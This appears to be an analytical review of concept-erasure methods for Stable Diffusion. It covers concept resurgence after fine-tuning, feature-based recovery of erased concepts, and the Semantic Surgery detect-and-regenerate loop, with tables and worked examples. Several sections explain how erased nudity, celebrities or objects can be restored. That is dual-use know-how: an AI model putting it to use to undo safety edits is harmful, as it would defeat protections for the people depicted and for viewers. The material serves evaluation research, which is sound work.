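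At least for objects, some failures occurred simply because the text check missed a paraphrase. When Xiong and colleagues lowered the score at which the text check acts from 0.5 to 0.05, the failure rate for paraphrases fell from 6.4% to 3.5%. The visual check was off in both cases, so these misses accounted for nearly half of the failures on paraphrases. The failure rate for plain prompts stayed at 4.0%. The remaining failures may come from the denoiser's associations, remnants of the concept in the text, or detector mistakes. All these prompts named or described the target, so even a perfect breakdown of the causes wouldn't give the failure rate for prompts that do neither, such as "a road".

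Researchers could get the missing figure fairly easily by running a detector on the unedited model's pictures of ordinary scenes and counting how often each concept appears without being prompted. If an erasure has no effect on the prediction for a scene, the target will appear in that scene just as often afterward. Repeating the count after erasure would show how much each method reduces it. Each kind of scene would need a separate count, because the average over all prompts could be low even for a concept that appears in most pictures of roads but almost nowhere else.

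Erased concepts that belong to ordinary scenery should be the most likely to reappear. Trees stand beside roads, cars are parked in streets, and a picture of a village may well include a church. Most of the objects in the study by Lu and colleagues are less likely to appear without being named in the prompt, since few scenes include a French horn or a cassette player. Nudity is also a risk, as the bathing captions in the TEA experiment suggest.

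Celebrities appear to be among the concepts least prone to reappearing this way. Xiong and colleagues left the visual check off when they erased celebrities because they had observed minimal risk of persistence. This makes sense, since a prompt for a crowd or a portrait needs a face but rarely a particular person's. They also left the check off for artistic styles because they had no reliable detector for style, so their results don't show whether styles are prone to this kind of reappearance.

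## What remains in the weights after erasure, and how later training restores it

People often fine-tune a published image model, training it a little further on their own pictures. This can bring an erased concept back even if none of the new pictures show it. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) call this concept resurgence in *Unstable Unlearning*. In one of their examples, MACE removed Jennifer Aniston from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the model generated images of her again after fine-tuning on pictures of other celebrities.

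### Why a second small change can undo the first

Most erasure methods change the weights as little as possible, because larger changes harm other concepts. If the original weights are θ₀ and the erased weights are θ₀ + d, then d is small, and any training that moves the weights in the direction −d will tend to restore the concept.

Training on unrelated pictures can do this because all concepts share the same weights. Suppose the original model already drew the subjects of the new pictures well, so that θ₀ lies near a minimum of the fine-tuning loss L. Close to a minimum, the loss is roughly

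L(θ₀ + d) ≈ L(θ₀) + ½ dᵀH d

where the matrix H describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. One training step of size η changes the weights by −ηHd. The part of this step that leads back along d is proportional to dᵀHd, which is twice the extra loss that the erasure caused on the new pictures. In this approximation, fine-tuning undoes an erasure to the extent that the erasure harmed the pictures used for fine-tuning. If removing one celebrity made all faces slightly worse, training on other faces repairs the damage and part of the erasure with it. If the removal had no effect on other faces, the gradient is zero and the erasure stays.

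Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a more formal account. They analyse a linear model that predicts the noise in a noisy image x as Wx, and they assume that the erasure set W to zero in the directions belonging to the concept. With P as the projection onto those directions, the fine-tuning gradient satisfies

‖P ∇L‖ ≥ 2 √(1 − α) √γ

where 1 − α is the share of noise in x, and γ measures the overlap between the concept's directions and those of the fine-tuning gradients. They conclude that some resurgence is inevitable whenever there is any overlap.

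The bound supports less than that, so the case for resurgence rests on the experiments. The bound defines γ by the direction that overlaps least, so a single fine-tuning direction with no overlap makes γ zero and the bound trivial. The linear model also allows an exact calculation, which gives P∇L = −2√(1 − α) P whatever the new pictures show. This gradient arises because the erased model predicts no noise in the concept's directions, although noisy images contain noise in every direction. Correcting this error changes the weights but doesn't necessarily restore the concept. If the new pictures never vary in those directions, the model learns to treat everything there as noise and remove it.

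### Fine-tuning on other celebrities, characters and objects

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested seven erasure methods. Besides ESD, UCE and MACE, they used SDD, which trains the model to treat the concept's name like empty text, and EraseDiff, which sets up forgetting as a nested optimisation problem. The other two, SalUn and SHS, find the weights that matter most for the concept and then retrain them.

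They tested each method on four erasure tasks: 100 celebrities at once, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object (automobiles, ships and birds), and unsafe content such as violence and self-harm. They then fine-tuned each erased model on other material of the same kind. For the celebrity task they used 250 pictures of ten people who weren't on the erased list, and for the object task they used pictures of other things, such as trout, roses and lobsters. The table gives the percentage of images in which an automatic classifier detected the erased concept, before and after fine-tuning. All the prompts for celebrities, Iron Man and objects named the concept or a synonym.

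| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 0.0 → 35.5 | model unusable |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0.0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
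| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

EraseDiff generated erased celebrities least often before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning still reversed most of the erasure. A low rate straight after erasure therefore doesn't predict a low rate later. MACE lost part of its effect on celebrities and none on objects. The Iron Man figures come from only five prompts and have wide error margins.

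Some small changes in the table reflect weak initial erasure rather than robustness. SalUn had barely erased the objects. For unsafe content, the researchers chose prompts that had produced inappropriate images at least 70% of the time, so UCE's 64.9% means it had removed very little.

UCE did succeed on celebrities, however, and the results on Stable Diffusion 2.1 were similar, with UCE going from 0.2% to 0.4% and ESD from 29.1% to 92.9%. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that UCE's erasure holds because it maps a name directly to something more general, such as "a celebrity", and changes only cross-attention. The argument about dᵀHd also suggests that the erasure should hold, because UCE's edit barely affects other names and so leaves little for training on pictures of other celebrities to repair.

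The number of erased concepts mattered only for ESD, which lost more of its effect as the number grew. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, only 20 fine-tuning updates were enough to start bringing them back. For ESD, changing only the cross-attention weights during erasure gave nearly as much protection as changing all the weights.

The study probably overstates how often this happens in practice, because Suriyakumar and colleagues generated the fine-tuning pictures instead of collecting photographs. If they used the unedited Stable Diffusion, the erased model was trained to reproduce the original model's outputs, and θ₀ almost exactly minimized the loss. Training on photographs would move the weights towards a somewhat different point. For the characters, the fine-tuning captions also had the same five forms as the test prompts, such as "A portrait of" followed by a name, so they overlapped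 with the test prompts more than a user's captions would.

They also tested prompts for objects that had not been erased, a case closer to the road with trees. After fine-tuning, these prompts in rare cases produced an erased object, such as an automobile in response to "A photo of an airplane". Across 2,000 prompts, the highest average rate was 0.8%, for SDD, and the rate was zero for EraseDiff, SHS and SalUn. The count includes only images in which the erased object was absent before fine-tuning, so it leaves out any cars that already appeared in the erased model's street scenes. At such low rates, classifier errors could also account for part of the total.

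### Putting faded features back

Researchers can also test what an erased model can still draw by changing its internal activations during generation, leaving its weights alone. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, so that each feature can be examined and changed separately. Shi and colleagues trained the autoencoders only on activations from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, then used the same dictionary to describe the erased models' activations.

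To find a concept's features, they ran both models on pairs of prompts that described the same scene and differed only in the target, such as "cat" and "dog". Write m for a feature's average difference in activity between the two prompts in the original model, and m′ for the same difference in the erased model. The feature's persistence is

R = m′ / m, limited to values between 0 and 1

R is near 1 if the feature still distinguishes cats from dogs after the erasure, and near 0 if it no longer does. The researchers selected 30 features that had responded reliably in the original model and had faded in the erased one. They added these features back at three places in the denoiser, at every step, in proportion to their original values m. The addition was the same for every prompt and seed. They tested it on scenes they hadn't used to find the features, and compared it with adding the same values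 to randomly chosen features.

The audit covered six erasure methods and 13 concepts. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough test images, meaning images where the original model drew the concept and the erased one didn't. Shi and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if a detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than with random features and a statistical test confirmed the difference. Concepts were recovered in 40 of the 67 combinations under at least one of the two rules they tried for choosing the three places. These included 26 of the 28 combinations for objects and nudity, and 14 of the 39 for styles and copyrighted characters and logos.

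| Method | Combinations recovered |
|---|---|
| UCE | 9 of 13 |
| ESD-x | 8 of 13 |
| MACE | 7 of 12 |
| SDErasure | 7 of 10 |
| SPEED | 4 of 6 |
| ESD-u | 5 of 13 |

UCE withstood fine-tuning best but also had the most recoveries here. These results are compatible because training on other names hardly changes UCE's edit, while the layers that draw the concept remain and respond when someone supplies its features in another way. Lu and colleagues found the same with half-formed images, as expected of a method that changes guidance more than likelihood. ESD-u, the only one of the six methods to change layers outside cross-attention, had the lowest share of recoveries.

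Shi and colleagues also added features with a high persistence R, meaning those that had stayed active. In almost every combination, these restored the concept no better than the faded features did. In the tested images, the features had faded and the concept was gone, yet a fixed addition often brought it back. Low concept-related activity therefore does not guarantee that a concept will stay erased.

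The rates in the main experiment are probably too high. Shi and colleagues call it exploratory because they adjusted the method after seeing test results and reused some scenes. For cats erased with UCE, the detector found a cat in 76% of the images in that experiment. When they fixed the procedure first and generated new scenes, it found one in 7 of 48 images, compared with none for random features. That gap of about 15 percentage points is below their own 20-point threshold. They also tested the same case using the feature-scoring rule from SAeUron, a method that erases concepts with sparse autoencoders, and got 21 of 48, against 8 of 48 with their own rule. A test on FLUX.1-schnell, a newer model, gave 11 of 48, against 8 of 48 for random features, which is too close to mean much.

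Detectors can also count fragments as the concept, such as cat fur without a cat. Human raters found a recognisable cat in the right scene in 10 of 20 sampled UCE cat images, compared with 1 of 20 for random features. The effect is real in this case, but weaker than the detector results indicated.

When Shi and colleagues added the full average difference in activations instead of selected features, the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner returned. The poor recovery of styles with selected features therefore doesn't show that erasure removes styles more thoroughly. A painter's style may be spread over too many features for 30 of them to reproduce it.

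### Recovery or fresh learning

When an erased concept comes back after fine-tuning, the model may have recovered something that was still in its weights, or it may have learned the concept again. Relearning is plausible because Stable Diffusion can learn a new face from a handful of pictures.

The model is unlikely to have relearned the celebrities from the fine-tuning pictures, though. Those pictures showed ten other people, including George Takei and Jimmy Carter, and can't teach a model what Jennifer Aniston looks like. The training may have taught the model something general, such as to draw a particular face when a prompt contains a name. But the details of her face must have come from weights that the erasure left in place, perhaps together with the text encoder's vector for her name. The same argument applies to ships and automobiles that return after training on trout and roses.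 The doubt about generated training pictures doesn't weaken it, because those pictures didn't show the erased people.

Fine-tuning on the erased concept itself is much weaker evidence that the concept remained in the weights. Shi and colleagues refer to earlier tests in which researchers trained on a few examples of the concept or ran the erasure's own training in reverse, and the concept returned. These tests matter for security because they show that an erasure is easy to reverse. But the examples contain the same information that the tests are meant to detect in the weights, so a good likeness afterwards could come from either the examples or the weights.

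The feature audit has a related problem, because the added features come from the original model. In one control, they produced the concept even when the prompt left it out. Shi and colleagues therefore say it is unresolved how much information remains in the erased model. I think some must remain, because a fixed addition, identical at every position in the image, can't specify where a cat's ears go or how the cat sits on a particular chair.

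Several controls would help to separate recovery from learning:

- Researchers could train a small model from the start on data without the concept, and then fine-tune it and an erased model on the same examples. If the erased model needs far fewer examples, the difference measures what it had kept. At Stable Diffusion's size this would be very expensive.
- A cheaper version uses a newly invented character that no model has seen. If an erased model learns this character as fast as it regains an old one, the regained one may be mostly fresh learning.
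- The direction in which the weights move is also informative. Recovery should take them back along −d, towards the original model, while fresh learning could take them elsewhere.

The first two comparisons need concepts of similar difficulty. Results should be recorded throughout training, because after enough examples every model will draw the concept and the difference between them will disappear.

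### Feedback without a change to the weights

A feedback loop that corrects only the text embedding doesn't change the model's weights, so the model keeps its full ability to draw the concept. Later fine-tuning has no edit to reverse, and in that respect the loop is more stable than ESD. But the loop has to run every time the model generates an image, and anyone who has the weights can leave it out, as users did with the safety filter in the first Stable Diffusion.

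Fine-tuning can still affect the feedback loop indirectly. If it changes the text encoder, the direction that represented "tree" may no longer do so, and if it changes the denoiser, the same correction may have a weaker effect on the image. A detector that examines the finished image doesn't depend on either component. It could also be used with a model whose weights were changed to erase a concept, where it would detect a celebrity restored by fine-tuning as readily as a tree beside a road.

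## Checking the finished image, correcting the text and generating again

Semantic Surgery, the method of Xiong and colleagues, removed the trees from the picture of "a road" in a second pass. It checks for a target first in the prompt's text embedding and then in the finished image, and it can correct the embedding after either check.

### Scoring and correcting the prompt

The method represents a target by a direction in the space of text embeddings,

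D = φ(target) − φ("")

where φ is the text encoder, so φ("tree") is the embedding of the word "tree" and φ("") is the embedding of an empty prompt. Both are sequences of 77 vectors, because Stable Diffusion pads short prompts to that length. Subtracting φ("") takes out what the encoder produces for any text and leaves what the word adds. In CLIP's encoder, "tree" affects every position after its own, including the padding, so subtracting D changes almost the whole sequence.

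The idea comes from arithmetic with word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" roughly equals "queen" minus "woman". By the same reasoning, a prompt with the target, minus the target's name, should roughly equal the prompt without the target, minus the empty prompt. Rearranging gives

e′ = e − ρD

where e is the prompt's embedding and e′ is the embedding of the same prompt without the target. The factor ρ is 1 if the prompt conveys the target and 0 if it doesn't. Taking the inner product of both sides with D gives a formula for this factor:

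ρ = (e·D − e′·D) / ‖D‖²

The method can't use the formula directly, because e′ is the embedding it is trying to find. It estimates ρ from e alone. Treating each sequence as one long vector, it computes the cosine a between e and D, and converts it into a presence score

s = sigmoid((a − b)/g) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)/g))

Here b is a threshold and g sets how sharply the score rises around it. If s is at least 0.5, the method subtracts sD from e; otherwise it leaves e unchanged. Since s equals 0.5 exactly when a = b, this is the same as checking whether the cosine is at least b.

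The thresholds are all negative. Xiong and colleagues used −0.12 for the CIFAR-10 objects, −0.06 for nudity, and values as low as −0.30 in other experiments. Even a prompt about trees can have a negative cosine with D, because e·D is e·φ("tree") minus e·φ(""), and the second term can be larger. A cosine of zero therefore has no special meaning, and the threshold has to come from examples. Simply removing the prompt's component along D could also go wrong. At a cosine of −0.04, that component is negative, so removing it would add a little of D.

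To see whether a threshold can separate the two kinds of prompt, the researchers generated 300 prompts for each of several concepts, including "chair", "nude", "Van Gogh" and "red". A hundred contained the concept's name, a hundred contained a synonym or close variant, and a hundred contained something unrelated of the same type, such as "lamp" for "chair". The cosines of the unrelated prompts were mostly lower than the rest, with little overlap, so b could be set between the two groups. A program assembled the prompts from fixed lists of objects, scenes and styles, which makes them more uniform than those users write. A prompt that describes a chair without naming it could easily fall below b, along with the unrelated prompts.

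For the steepness, the paper derives

g = ε / ln((1 − δ)/δ)

where δ is the largest acceptable error in s and ε is the distance from b at which the score must be that accurate. All the experiments used g = 0.02. With this value, the error falls to 2% when the cosine is about 0.08 away from b, since 0.02 × ln 49 ≈ 0.08. Outside that narrow band, the method subtracts either nothing or nearly all of D.

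The exact amount subtracted may not matter much. In tests without the detector, the CIFAR-10 results stayed about the same as g rose from 0.02 to 1.0. At g = 1, even a cosine 0.3 above the threshold gives a score of only 0.57, so by the formula the method would have subtracted little more than half of D. If so, subtracting half of D removed these objects about as well as subtracting all of it, and whether the method subtracted mattered more than how much. The threshold b had a clear effect, and values between about −0.12 and −0.06 worked best.

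### Why several targets share one phrase

When a prompt conveys more than one target, subtracting the sum of their directions can remove too much. Xiong and colleagues illustrate this with gulls and sparrows. Suppose D for "gull" is u + x, where u is common to all birds and x is specific to gulls, and D for "sparrow" is u + y, where y is specific to sparrows. Subtracting their sum, 2u + x + y, removes the common part twice. This pushes the embedding away from birds in general, which harms pictures of any other bird in the prompt.

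The method instead joins the names with a comma and encodes them together:

D = φ("gull, sparrow") − φ("")

The encoder processes the two words as one text about birds, so their joint embedding should contain the part they share roughly once. Joint encoding also limits the size of the correction, because the embedding of a phrase stays about as large as that of any other text, while a sum of directions tends to get longer with every target.

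The published comparison uses the prompt "dog and cat playing together", with both animals as targets. Subtracting the summed directions produced a muddled picture. Using the joint phrase instead produced a picture of children playing, because the prompt still included "playing" and the denoiser replaced the animals with a likely substitute. This is a single example, and the paper gives no scores for the two approaches across many prompts.

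Only targets that pass the text check go into the phrase. This matters for long lists, such as the 100 celebrities in one experiment, whose names wouldn't all fit into 77 positions. The method can also order the names by score.

The method then applies one strength to the whole phrase, the highest score of any target in it. If "sparrow" scores 0.98 and "gull" scores 0.55, it subtracts 0.98 of the joint direction, so it treats an uncertain gull almost as if it were certain. One of the two targets may also contribute less to the joint direction than it would alone, because in CLIP the vector for "sparrow" can include information from "gull" before it, but the vector for "gull" can't include information from "sparrow".

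### The loop, step by step

The full procedure with the detector is as follows:

1. Compute a presence score s for each target, and put the targets with s of at least 0.5 into a text list.
2. Subtract the joint direction for this list from e, and generate the first image. If the list is empty, use e as it is.
3. Run the detector on the image. Put every target whose detection score v reaches a visual threshold into an image list.
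4. If the image list is empty, deliver the first image.
5. Otherwise, combine the two lists and compute a new joint direction D* for all the targets in them.
6. Set the strength s* to the largest value among the text scores s and the scaled detection scores λv.
7. Subtract s*D* from the original embedding e, generate a second image and deliver it.

Xiong and colleagues set the factor λ to 1, its maximum. They detected objects with LandingAI's Agentic Object Detection and nudity with NudeNet.

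Step 7 starts again from the original embedding e, so the new correction replaces the first one. Subtracting from the corrected embedding would remove the targets in the text list twice, with the same side effects as adding up overlapping directions. But starting again from e also limits the total subtraction to at most one full D*, even if a target keeps reappearing.

The same denoiser generates both images, so the new embedding has to counteract the model's associations through guidance. If the prediction with the corrected prompt is less tree-like than the prediction with empty text, guidance enlarges that difference and pushes the image away from trees.

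### Two roads with trees

Two cases with invented scores for the target "tree" illustrate when the loop helps. Both use the paper's settings for objects, b = −0.12 and g = 0.02.

In the first case, the prompt is "a road", and its cosine with D is −0.20. The presence score is

s = sigmoid((−0.20 + 0.12)/0.02) = sigmoid(−4) ≈ 0.02

This is far below 0.5, so the method generates the first image from the unchanged embedding, and the denoiser puts trees beside the road. The detector finds them with a score of 0.83. The text list was empty, so "tree" enters the combined list through the image alone, and the strength is 0.83. The second image comes from

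e − 0.83D

The equation that justified the first correction doesn't apply here. It subtracts ρD, and ρ is 0 for a prompt that doesn't convey trees. The loop subtracts far more of "tree" than the prompt contained, so the correction works more like a negative prompt than like the removal of a word.

In the second case, the prompt is "a road lined with oaks" and the cosine is −0.04. Now

s = sigmoid((−0.04 + 0.12)/0.02) = sigmoid(4) ≈ 0.98

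and the method subtracts 0.98D before it generates anything. Suppose that a tree appears anyway, with a detection score of 0.90. The combined list contains only "tree", as the text list did, so the direction is the same. The strength is the larger of 0.98 and 0.90, which is still 0.98. The second pass therefore uses exactly the same embedding as the first.

With a single target, the loop can strengthen the correction only if the detection score v is higher than the text score s. In terms of the cosine, this means

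a < b + g ln(v/(1 − v))

For v = 0.90, the limit is −0.12 + 0.02 × ln 9 ≈ −0.08. When the cosine is below −0.12, the text check subtracted nothing, so the loop adds a correction. Between −0.12 and −0.08, the loop strengthens the existing correction, and above −0.08 it changes nothing. As written, the loop therefore mainly corrects what the text check missed, and does little when a target still appears after a full correction.

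The exception is a second target. Suppose "car" is also on the list of targets, and the detector finds a car, with a score of 0.70, on the road lined with oaks. The new phrase is "tree, car", so the direction changes. The strength stays at 0.98, so the value that the text check gave for "tree" also applies to "car".

### What a repeated embedding would produce

If the embedding is unchanged, the result of a second pass depends on the seed. The paper doesn't state whether the second pass reuses the seed from the first. With the same seed, the second image is identical to the first and still contains the tree. With a new seed, the second pass is an ordinary redraw, and the tree may or may not reappear.

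The seed also affects how much a successful second pass proves. If 60% of a model's pictures for "a road" contain trees, 40% of new seeds would produce a road without trees even with no correction. The published pair of road pictures is good evidence for the correction only if both came from the same seed. Xiong and colleagues have released their code, so readers can check how the seed is set and whether the strength can exceed 1.

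Under the published formulas, the strength can't exceed 1. The presence score is always below 1, and the detection score is at most 1 and is multiplied by a λ of 1.0. The paper describes the strength in the nudity experiment as "amplified" by λ, but multiplying by 1.0 leaves it unchanged.

Allowing a larger strength would let the loop act in the second road case, but the right value is hard to choose. Luo, Ding and colleagues describe the same problem in *Concept Lancet* for image editing, such as turning a cat in an existing picture into a dog. Too much strength harms the picture's visual consistency, too little fails to make the edit, and the right amount can differ between source images.

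A detection score doesn't show how strong the correction should be either. It measures the detector's confidence that a tree is present, which has no fixed relation to how hard the tree is to remove. A small, sharply drawn tree might score 0.95 and disappear after a weak correction, while a forest in fog might score 0.60 and remain after a strong one. One could raise the strength in small steps, say from 1.0 to 1.2 and then 1.4, until the detector finds nothing. Each step would require generating another image, and the later ones might distort the scene.

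### One detection, four nudity concepts

For nudity, the detector's labels don't match the target words. Xiong and colleagues erased "nude", "naked", "sexual" and "erotic", but NudeNet detects exposed body parts, such as buttocks or female breasts. If any exposed part scores above a threshold, such as 0.6, their second pass therefore raises the erasure strength for all four words.

This makes the loop more useful than it was for the road lined with oaks. Suppose a prompt scores 0.98 for "nude" and below 0.5 for the other three words. The first pass subtracts the direction for "nude" alone. If NudeNet then finds an exposed breast with a score of 0.75, the loop adds all four words to the list. The strength remains 0.98, but the phrase changes from "nude" to "nude, naked, sexual, erotic", and the new direction may cover associations that "nude" alone left in place. The embedding stays the same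 only if the text check had already found all four words and given at least one of them a higher score than NudeNet gave the body part.

The rule also adds "sexual" and "erotic" to the correction in every case, although NudeNet's score for a single body part can't distinguish a sexual picture from a medical drawing or a marble statue. For a prompt about a statue, this may do no harm, or it may change the statue's pose and expression as well as its clothing.

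### Blocking the image or redrawing it

A system with a detector could skip the correction and either withhold a flagged image, as the filter in the first Stable Diffusion did, or generate a new one from the same text with a different seed. Xiong and colleagues don't test either option. They mention checkers for finished images only briefly, as tools that users can often circumvent. The loop depends on such a checker for its second pass, so anything that hides a target from the detector also prevents the correction.

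To compare the options, suppose again that 60% of the model's pictures for "a road" contain trees. Suppose also that the detector misses the trees in 10% of those pictures and never reports trees that aren't there, and that 10% of the second images, generated from the corrected text, still contain trees.

| Procedure | Requests that yield a picture | Delivered pictures with trees | Images generated per request |
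|---|---|---|---|
| Block flagged images | 46% | 13% | 1 |
| Redraw once, deliver the result | 100% | 38% | 1.54 |
| Redraw until the detector finds nothing | 100% | 13% | 2.17 |
| Two-pass loop | 100% | 11% | 1.54 |
| Two-pass loop, then block if flagged again | 95% | 7% | 1.54 |

Blocking uses the least compute, but it refuses more than half of the requests for a harmless picture of a road. A single redraw often fails, because the new image is as likely to contain trees as the first one was. The loop does better with the same compute if the correction works as well as assumed. If neither the embedding nor the seed changes, every detected tree remains, and 60% of the delivered pictures contain trees.

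The ranking depends on how often the concept appears. If only 5% of road pictures had trees, a single redraw would leave trees in 0.7% of delivered pictures and the loop in about 1%, so changing the text would bring no benefit. If 95% had trees, redrawing until the detector found nothing would take about seven images per request, and about two-thirds of the delivered pictures would still contain trees that the detector had missed, compared with 18% for the loop. Correcting the text is therefore most useful for strong associations, where the model rarely draws the scene without the concept.

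Redrawing has an advantage in locality that the table doesn't show. It doesn't change the prompt's meaning, so it delivers the pictures the model would have drawn anyway, except those in which the detector found a tree. The loop changes the text, and subtracting "tree" may also remove hedges, grass or the countryside around the road. Redrawing also works for anything a detector can recognise, while the loop additionally needs the target to have a clear direction in the text embedding.

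The loop adds little computing time as long as few images need a second pass. On one RTX 4090 graphics card, Xiong and colleagues measured 3.11 seconds per image for the unedited model and 3.21 seconds with the text check. Two passes took 6.43 seconds. On the I2P prompts, the loop averaged 4.09 seconds per image, close to the 4.07 seconds for SLD and 3.96 for SAFREE.

That average implies that about 27% of the prompts led to a second pass, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. Without the loop, NudeNet made only 47 detections across the 4,703 prompts, so at most 1% of the images contained anything it flagged. The threshold for triggering a second pass may have been lower than the one for counting nudity, or the timing may have been measured on a different set of prompts. If the threshold was lower, the loop regenerated many images that would have counted as clean.

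The procedure has no third check, so the system delivers the second image whether or not the correction worked. Adding one would require only another run of the detector. In the invented road example, blocking images that the detector flags a second time lowers the share of delivered images that contain trees from 11% to 7%, but the system then refuses about 5% of requests. The system could also redraw those images with a new seed, which would help even where the corrected embedding had stayed the same.

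## What the tests and the proof of the two-pass method show

Xiong and colleagues ran Semantic Surgery with and without its feedback loop on Stable Diffusion 1.4. With the loop, erased objects appeared less often and NudeNet detected almost no nudity, but the model drew other objects slightly less reliably. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from correcting the text, because a second image can lack the target by chance.

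### With and without the loop

The object test is the CIFAR-10 comparison described earlier, and OWL-ViT again checks for the erased object. The table's last column shows how often OWL-ViT found the right object when the prompt described one of the other nine classes. The first three settings have no loop and differ only in the text score at which the method starts to subtract.

| Setting | Erased object, plain prompts | Erased object, paraphrases | Other objects |
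|---|---|---|---|
| Text check at 0.95 | 4.5% | 24.2% | 88.40% |
| Text check at 0.5 (default) | 4.0% | 6.4% | 87.38% |
| Text check at 0.05 | 4.0% | 3.5% | 84.90% |
| Text check at 0.5, with loop | 1.5% | 2.0% | 85.56% |
| Unedited model | 99.1% | 87.2% | 87.33% |

The published rates imply about 1,000 images from plain prompts and 500 from paraphrases. At those sample sizes, the loop reduced failures from 40 to 15 on plain prompts and from 32 to 10 on paraphrases, more than chance would explain. It also lost about 82 of the 4,500 images of other objects, which the method without the loop drew as reliably as the unedited model. Xiong and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to detector errors, such as mistaking a truck for an automobile. Differences of about one point in the last column mean little, since the strictest text check scored higher than the unedited model.

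They also report a harmonic mean of the three measures, which rose from 92.18 to 93.58 with the loop. Two of the three measure completeness, so the mean gives completeness more weight than locality. If those two are averaged first, so that completeness and locality count equally, the gain shrinks from 1.4 points to about 0.5.

The loop isn't the main reason Semantic Surgery outperforms other methods on paraphrased objects. Without the loop, it left the object in 6.4% of those images, compared with 10.0% for Receler, the best of the other methods. On plain prompts, MACE left the object in 0.4% of images, which is better than Semantic Surgery's 1.5% even with the loop.

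The paper's closest test of stronger single-pass erasure lowers the text threshold to 0.05. The loop left fewer erased objects than this setting for both kinds of prompt, with about the same locality. That is good evidence for checking the image, but a full comparison would also include subtracting the target's direction from every prompt, whatever its score. With a threshold of 0.05, a prompt that scores 0.02, like the invented example "a road", would still reach the denoiser unchanged.

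### Correction or a lucky redraw

The results at different thresholds also help explain what the second pass did. At a threshold of 0.95, any plain prompt that scored lower would have gone through uncorrected, and the unedited model draws the object for almost every plain prompt. Since the failure rate was only 4.5%, practically all the plain prompts must have scored at least 0.95.

Each of these tests had a single target, so under the published formulas the second pass could raise the strength only from 0.95 or more to at most 1. With the same seed, such a small change should barely alter the picture, especially since much larger changes in strength had little effect on the results in other tests. Yet 25 of the 40 failures disappeared. Most likely, the second pass used a new seed, and most of the gain on plain prompts came from generating a new image. The first pass fails on only 4% of plain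 prompts, so another attempt with the same text would usually succeed. The other possibility is that the code applies a stronger correction than the paper describes.

The loop contributed more on paraphrases. Nearly half of the failures there came from prompts that the text check had missed, so the first pass subtracted nothing. Redrawing from an unchanged paraphrase would usually fail, because the unedited model draws the object 87.2% of the time. Most of the improvement on these prompts therefore probably came from the correction itself.

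Researchers could separate the two effects by generating two replacements for every flagged image, one from the same text with a new seed and one from the corrected text with the old seed. No one seems to have published this comparison for Semantic Surgery.

### Using NudeNet to correct and to score

On the 4,703 I2P prompts, the loop reduced NudeNet detections from 47 to 1. The unedited model produced 751. These totals count body parts, so one image can contribute several detections, and more than half of the 751 were armpits, bellies or feet. Xiong and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for the 47, some of which may have been only bare feet. The remaining detection was of buttocks.

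In the object test, LandingAI's detector triggered the second pass, and a separate detector, OWL-ViT, scored the results to avoid bias. In the nudity test, NudeNet did both. Xiong and colleagues scored images at a threshold of 0.6 and give 0.6 as an example of the threshold for triggering a second pass. If both thresholds were 0.6, any first image that passed the loop's check would also be scored as clean, so only second images could add to the total. A filter that withheld every flagged image would then score zero without correcting anything.

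Suppose NudeNet misses a fifth of all nude images and makes one detection in each of the others. Its 47 detections would then mean about 59 nude images. If the loop corrected 46 of the 47 flagged images, one flagged image and the 12 that NudeNet missed would remain. NudeNet's count would fall by 98%, but the true number would fall by 78%, from 59 to 13.

The improvement was smaller in the object test, which used a separate detector. Failures across both kinds of prompt fell by 65%, from 72 to 25. Part of the difference may be real, because the nudity loop can extend the correction to all four target words, while the object loop had only one target word. Human raters or a different nudity detector could check a sample of the images that NudeNet passed.

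The shared detector also makes the comparison with other methods uneven. In the same test, NudeNet made 55 detections for ESD-u, 82 for SAFREE and 123 for MACE, but none of these methods used NudeNet to decide which images to replace. The fairer figure for Semantic Surgery is 47 detections without the loop, which is still the lowest count but only slightly below ESD-u's.

### How many prompts took a second pass

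The timings suggest that 27% of the I2P prompts, or about 1,285, took a second pass, but even the unedited model produced only 751 detections. With 47 second passes, the average time per image would have been 3.24 seconds instead of 4.09.

There are two possible explanations besides a lower threshold for the second pass or a different set of timed prompts. The loop may have reacted to more of NudeNet's labels, which include faces and clothed body parts. Or the average may include work that the other timings leave out, in which case the 27% is too high. Two passes took almost exactly twice as long as one, which leaves about 0.01 seconds for the detector. If running NudeNet and saving files added 0.85 seconds per image to the I2P average alone, second passes on 1% of prompts would be enough to explain that average.

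If the loop did redraw 27% of the images, more than 1,200 of the redrawn images would have counted as clean, and the paper doesn't measure how they changed.

Its quality scores do suggest that the nudity settings affected ordinary pictures. When Xiong and colleagues erased 100 artistic styles, the FID and CLIP score on COCO captions were identical to the unedited model's, at 14.04 and 31.34, as one would expect if the text check never acted on an ordinary caption. With the nudity settings, the FID was 12.2 and the CLIP score 30.75, so by these measures the images looked more like photographs but matched their captions less well. Scores computed over 30,000 captions are unlikely to move that far unless many of the images changed, though they can't show whether the text check or the loop caused the changes.

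### Styles, celebrities and attacks

Xiong and colleagues ran the remaining tests on the text correction alone, without the loop. After they erased 100 artists, the CLIP score between image and prompt fell from 29.63 to 20.75 for those artists. For 100 other artists, it fell only from 28.90 to 28.84. After they erased 100 celebrities, a face recogniser identified the erased people in about 0.5% of images and other celebrities in about 94%. The prompts in the style test all named an artist, so the test doesn't show what would happen with a prompt like "starry night", which doesn't name one.

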